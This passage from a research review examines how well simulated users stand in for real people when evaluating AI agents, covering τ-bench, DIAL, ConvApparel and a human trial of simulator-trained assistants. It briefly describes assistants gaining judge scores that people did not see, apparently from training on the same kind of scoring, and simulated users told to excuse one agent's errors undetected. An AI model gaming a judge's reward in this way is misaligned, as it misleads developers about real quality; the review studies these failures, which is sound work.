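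The comparison has a serious problem, though, because the human success rate probably comes from a different agent. Phan and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, but their human rate is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2, so they probably took it from that study. If GPT-5.5 is the better agent, it would also have succeeded more often with people. Part of the apparent inflation from the frontier models would then be real improvement, and a simulator that held GPT-5.5 to 63.6% would be harder to serve than a person. The spread between simulators doesn't depend on the human rate, and changing the simulated customer moved the same agent's success rate by more than 35 points.

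The results also don't isolate the effect of training for persistence. MIMESIS was trained on difficult behaviours, such as asking again for something unavailable, but the other trained simulators came closer to the human rate than the prompted models did without that training.

### Errors that depend on the task and the person

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), another study of τ-bench, kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Someone comparing two versions of an agent could easily mistake a nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

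They then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete 18 of the tasks. GPT-4o had played both customer and agent in five runs of every task, and the researchers picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from none to five, so the simulated success rate over the 18 tasks was 50% by design. The success rate with American participants was close to that, at 45.2%, but the ECE was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had failed every simulated run, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs.

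The underestimate on the hardest tasks comes partly from how the researchers chose them. A task with a true success rate of 20% would fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks were bound to look easier on another attempt, whether a person or a simulator played the customer. Chance failures can't explain the overestimate on the tasks of medium difficulty, although with three tasks per level, one unusual task could change the result a lot.

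The match also varied with who the people were:

| American participants | Agent's success rate | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |

The gap between dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people, so its figure is less certain than the others, which come from about 40 people per age group. Differences between countries were smaller and could be due to chance.

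The study doesn't show why the agent did worse with some speakers. They may have phrased requests in ways it misunderstood, given up sooner, or both. A simulator with one continuation rate fitted to all users could therefore give a fair estimate for one group and a poor one for another. The result is also a reason to report who the human participants were, since a simulator calibrated only on speakers of Standard American English would have seemed better than it was.

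### DIAL: predicting which chatbots fail more often

The studies described so far tested whether a simulator gives the right score. A developer choosing between chatbots may care more about whether the simulator ranks them correctly. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DIAL* for Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on up to 160,000 sessions with real users, then improved it in three rounds:

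1. The simulator holds conversations with the chatbot.
2. A new discriminator learns to tell them from real sessions. After each user message, it gives a probability *p* that the user is real.
3. Each message gets a reward for how much it changes that probability: ln(p/(1 − p)) after the message, minus the same quantity before it.
4. At the two messages with the lowest rewards, the simulator writes eight alternatives.
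5. The simulator trains on pairs of a better and a worse message, using *direct preference optimisation*, which makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The researchers keep a pair only if the better message has a positive reward and the worse one a negative reward.

If the library patron from the introduction answers a refusal with "Great, thank you" and the discriminator's probability drops from 60% to 20%, the reward is ln 0.25 − ln 1.5, or about −1.8. The program would then probably look for a replacement. DIAL's discriminator, unlike UserLM-2.0's, reads both sides of the conversation, so it can in principle learn which reactions suit which replies.

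To test the simulators, the researchers calculated the share of messages with an "issue", such as an unempathetic reply or a circular conversation, in real and simulated sessions with each of 14 chatbots. The correlations (*r*) between the real and simulated rates are below, with intervals calculated for this report from the 14 data points.

| Simulator | r | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
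| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.48 | −0.06 to 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.63 | 0.15 to 0.87 |
| Fine-tuned, before DIAL | 0.53 | 0.00 to 0.83 |
| After two rounds of DIAL | 0.82 | 0.51 to 0.94 |
| After three rounds | 0.78 | 0.43 to 0.93 |

Each simulator held 2,000 sessions, but the correlation is calculated from only 14 chatbots, and the intervals overlap so much that the improvement from DIAL is uncertain. The 0.82 is also the result for the best of several simulators, and choosing the best tends to inflate the figure.

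A high correlation doesn't show that the failure rates are right. If three chatbots failed in 1%, 2% and 3% of real messages and in 3%, 6% and 9% of simulated ones, *r* would be 1 even though the simulated rates were three times the real ones. According to Zhu and colleagues, the fine-tuned simulators already matched the overall rate of issues closely before DIAL, while the prompted models found far too few. Yet the prompted Llama had a slightly higher correlation than the fine-tuned simulator, so a developer needs to check both the correlation and the failure rates.

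The results also depend on how a "failure" is defined, because some issues count only if the user reacts. For instance, a circular conversation counts only if the user shows frustration or impatience, and an invented memory counts only if the user objects. A simulated user who never pushes back would therefore make the same chatbot replies look better. GPT-5 labelled the issues, and a person who reviewed 100 real sessions agreed with only 45.2% of the issues it had flagged.

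The researchers also used their simulator to repeat a live experiment in which they had changed three chatbots to reduce issues. In simulation, issues instead rose significantly for all three. With real users, issues rose significantly for one chatbot, from 2.71% to 3.56% of messages. The second had a smaller rise that could have been chance, and the third had a slight fall, from 1.54% to 1.42%. The paper describes the directions as consistent across all three, which the third result contradicts. The experiment used the fine-tuned simulator from before DIAL, so it isn't evidence for the adversarial training.

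The issues most relevant to safety are failing to follow the crisis protocol and giving medical diagnoses. Both are on the researchers' list, but the correlation combines every kind of issue. A simulator could predict repetitive questions well but fail to predict which chatbot gives a diagnosis after the third request.

A simulator can also rank agents correctly without simulating individual users realistically. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators on real work sessions. The simulator from *SimulatorArena*, whose tasks include maths tutoring, best recovered a reference ranking of agents, but a different one was the most faithful to the users. The researchers also instructed simulated users to excuse one agent's errors and give it warmer feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three existing sets of simulator checks detected it.

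### Training against a simulator, then testing with people

Developers train assistants on simulated conversations, so simulators also affect how assistants behave. Phan and colleagues trained an agent against MIMESIS. It scored an average of 29.5 across nine other simulators, compared with 26.1 for an agent trained against GPT-5.5. No people took part in that test. Suh and colleagues did include people, and their results show why testing with people matters.

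Their trial compared copies of one small assistant: untrained, trained against a prompted user, or trained against a fine-tuned one. The 283 participants wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with two of the assistants side by side, choosing the better reply in each of at least five turns:

| Comparison | First assistant wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with prompted user vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
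| Trained with fine-tuned user vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs trained with prompted user | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

In simulation, both kinds of training had looked like a great success. Language models scored the assistants' conversations from 0 to 100:

| Assistant | With the prompted user | With the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 |
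| Trained with the prompted user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The two trained assistants scored almost the same in tests with the prompted user, although people noticed a difference between them. Tests with the fine-tuned user ranked them in the same order as people did. But in those tests, the assistant trained with the prompted user also scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, while people saw no improvement. Part of that gain may come from the judges, since the assistants had trained on rewards from the same kind of scoring. Making the simulated user more realistic doesn't correct errors in the judges' scoring.

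Giving the prompted user randomly assigned personas, such as an impatient user, helped somewhat. Language models compared the assistants' answers on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. The assistant trained with a plain prompted user beat the untrained one in 55.4% of comparisons. Adding personas raised its win rate to 61.3%, still below the 68.4% for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user.

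The human trial can't show how people would react to a refusal, because the participants wrote about harmless subjects and had to stay for five turns.

### Reacting to an assistant the simulator has never met

A simulator trained on old logs may have to react to a new assistant that refuses more often or explains itself less. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) introduced *counterfactual validation*, a way of testing how well simulators handle such changes.

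In one study, 897 paid participants shopped for clothes in 4,146 conversations. A helpful assistant handled about four fifths of the tasks, and a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords, went off topic and searched the catalogue poorly, handled the rest. Participants didn't know which assistant they had. Afterwards they reviewed each turn and rated how they had felt. Average frustration was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one, while average satisfaction was 0.38 and 0.23.

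The researchers let a simulator learn only from conversations with the good assistant, then had it shop with the bad one. A realistic simulator's frustration should rise about as much as people's did. Meshi and Goldman (2026), two of the researchers, report that a prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient, even though its instructions told it to quit if it became too annoyed. They report that a fine-tuned simulator and one given examples of similar conversations both became noticeably more frustrated and rejected more suggestions. Each simulator had 300 conversations with each assistant.

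This is encouraging for simulators that learn from real conversations, but it doesn't show that they reacted as strongly as people do. Meshi and colleagues compared the language model's ratings of users' feelings with people's own ratings, and found that the model exaggerated the difference between the two assistants. A trained discriminator also identified nearly all the simulated conversations as simulated, so a simulator can react in the right direction without passing as human.

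The method suits persistence because, like the stance gap, it tests how a user's behaviour changes with the assistant's, but it also requires the assistant to be unfamiliar. Suppose 30% of people try again after a refusal with an explanation, and 50% after one without. A simulator trained only on explained refusals has a retry rate of 30% in both cases, yet it passes any check based on the old logs. The developer then tests a new assistant that refuses without explaining and gives way on 5% of attempts. By the formula in the introduction, tests with the simulator would show failures in 7.0% of conversations, compared with 9.5% in tests with people.

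To run this test, a researcher could train a simulator on logs of only explained refusals, then compare its reactions to bare refusals with those of real users. The reverse experiment would be just as useful, since a simulator trained only on bare refusals may keep acting angry at an assistant that explains itself politely. *ConvApparel* can't supply the data because its bad assistant tries to help and fails, rather than refusing. A shopper who gets the wrong shoes has every reason to ask again, but someone who has been refused may not.

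### Which comparisons include safety refusals

None of these studies reports whether simulated and real users produce the same results after an assistant refuses on safety grounds:

| Study | What the users want | Refusals in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Airline and retail service | Company policy only |
| Phan and colleagues | Airline and retail service | Company policy only |
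| Seshadri and colleagues | Retail service | Company policy only |
| Zhu and colleagues (*DIAL*) | Mental health support | Safety rules apply, but no separate results |
| Suh and colleagues | Help with writing | Not examined |
| Meshi and colleagues | Clothes | None by design |

Refusals based on company policy are a partial substitute, because the customer may not accept "no" and an agent that gives way can fail the task. But most of the tasks depend on other things, such as finding the right order, so an error in how often simulated customers persist may hardly affect the overall score. A simulator with a good ECE on τ-bench could therefore still be badly wrong about safety failures, which depend much more on the number of attempts.

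A direct comparison would need a fairly large number of people because safety failures are usually rarer than failed bookings. If an assistant gives in during 5% of conversations with people and 10% with simulated users, a researcher would need about 430 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting the gap between 63.6% and 77.8% takes only about 160 of each. These numbers are for one assistant and one simulator. Checking whether the simulator ranks several assistants correctly would take separate conversations for each assistant.
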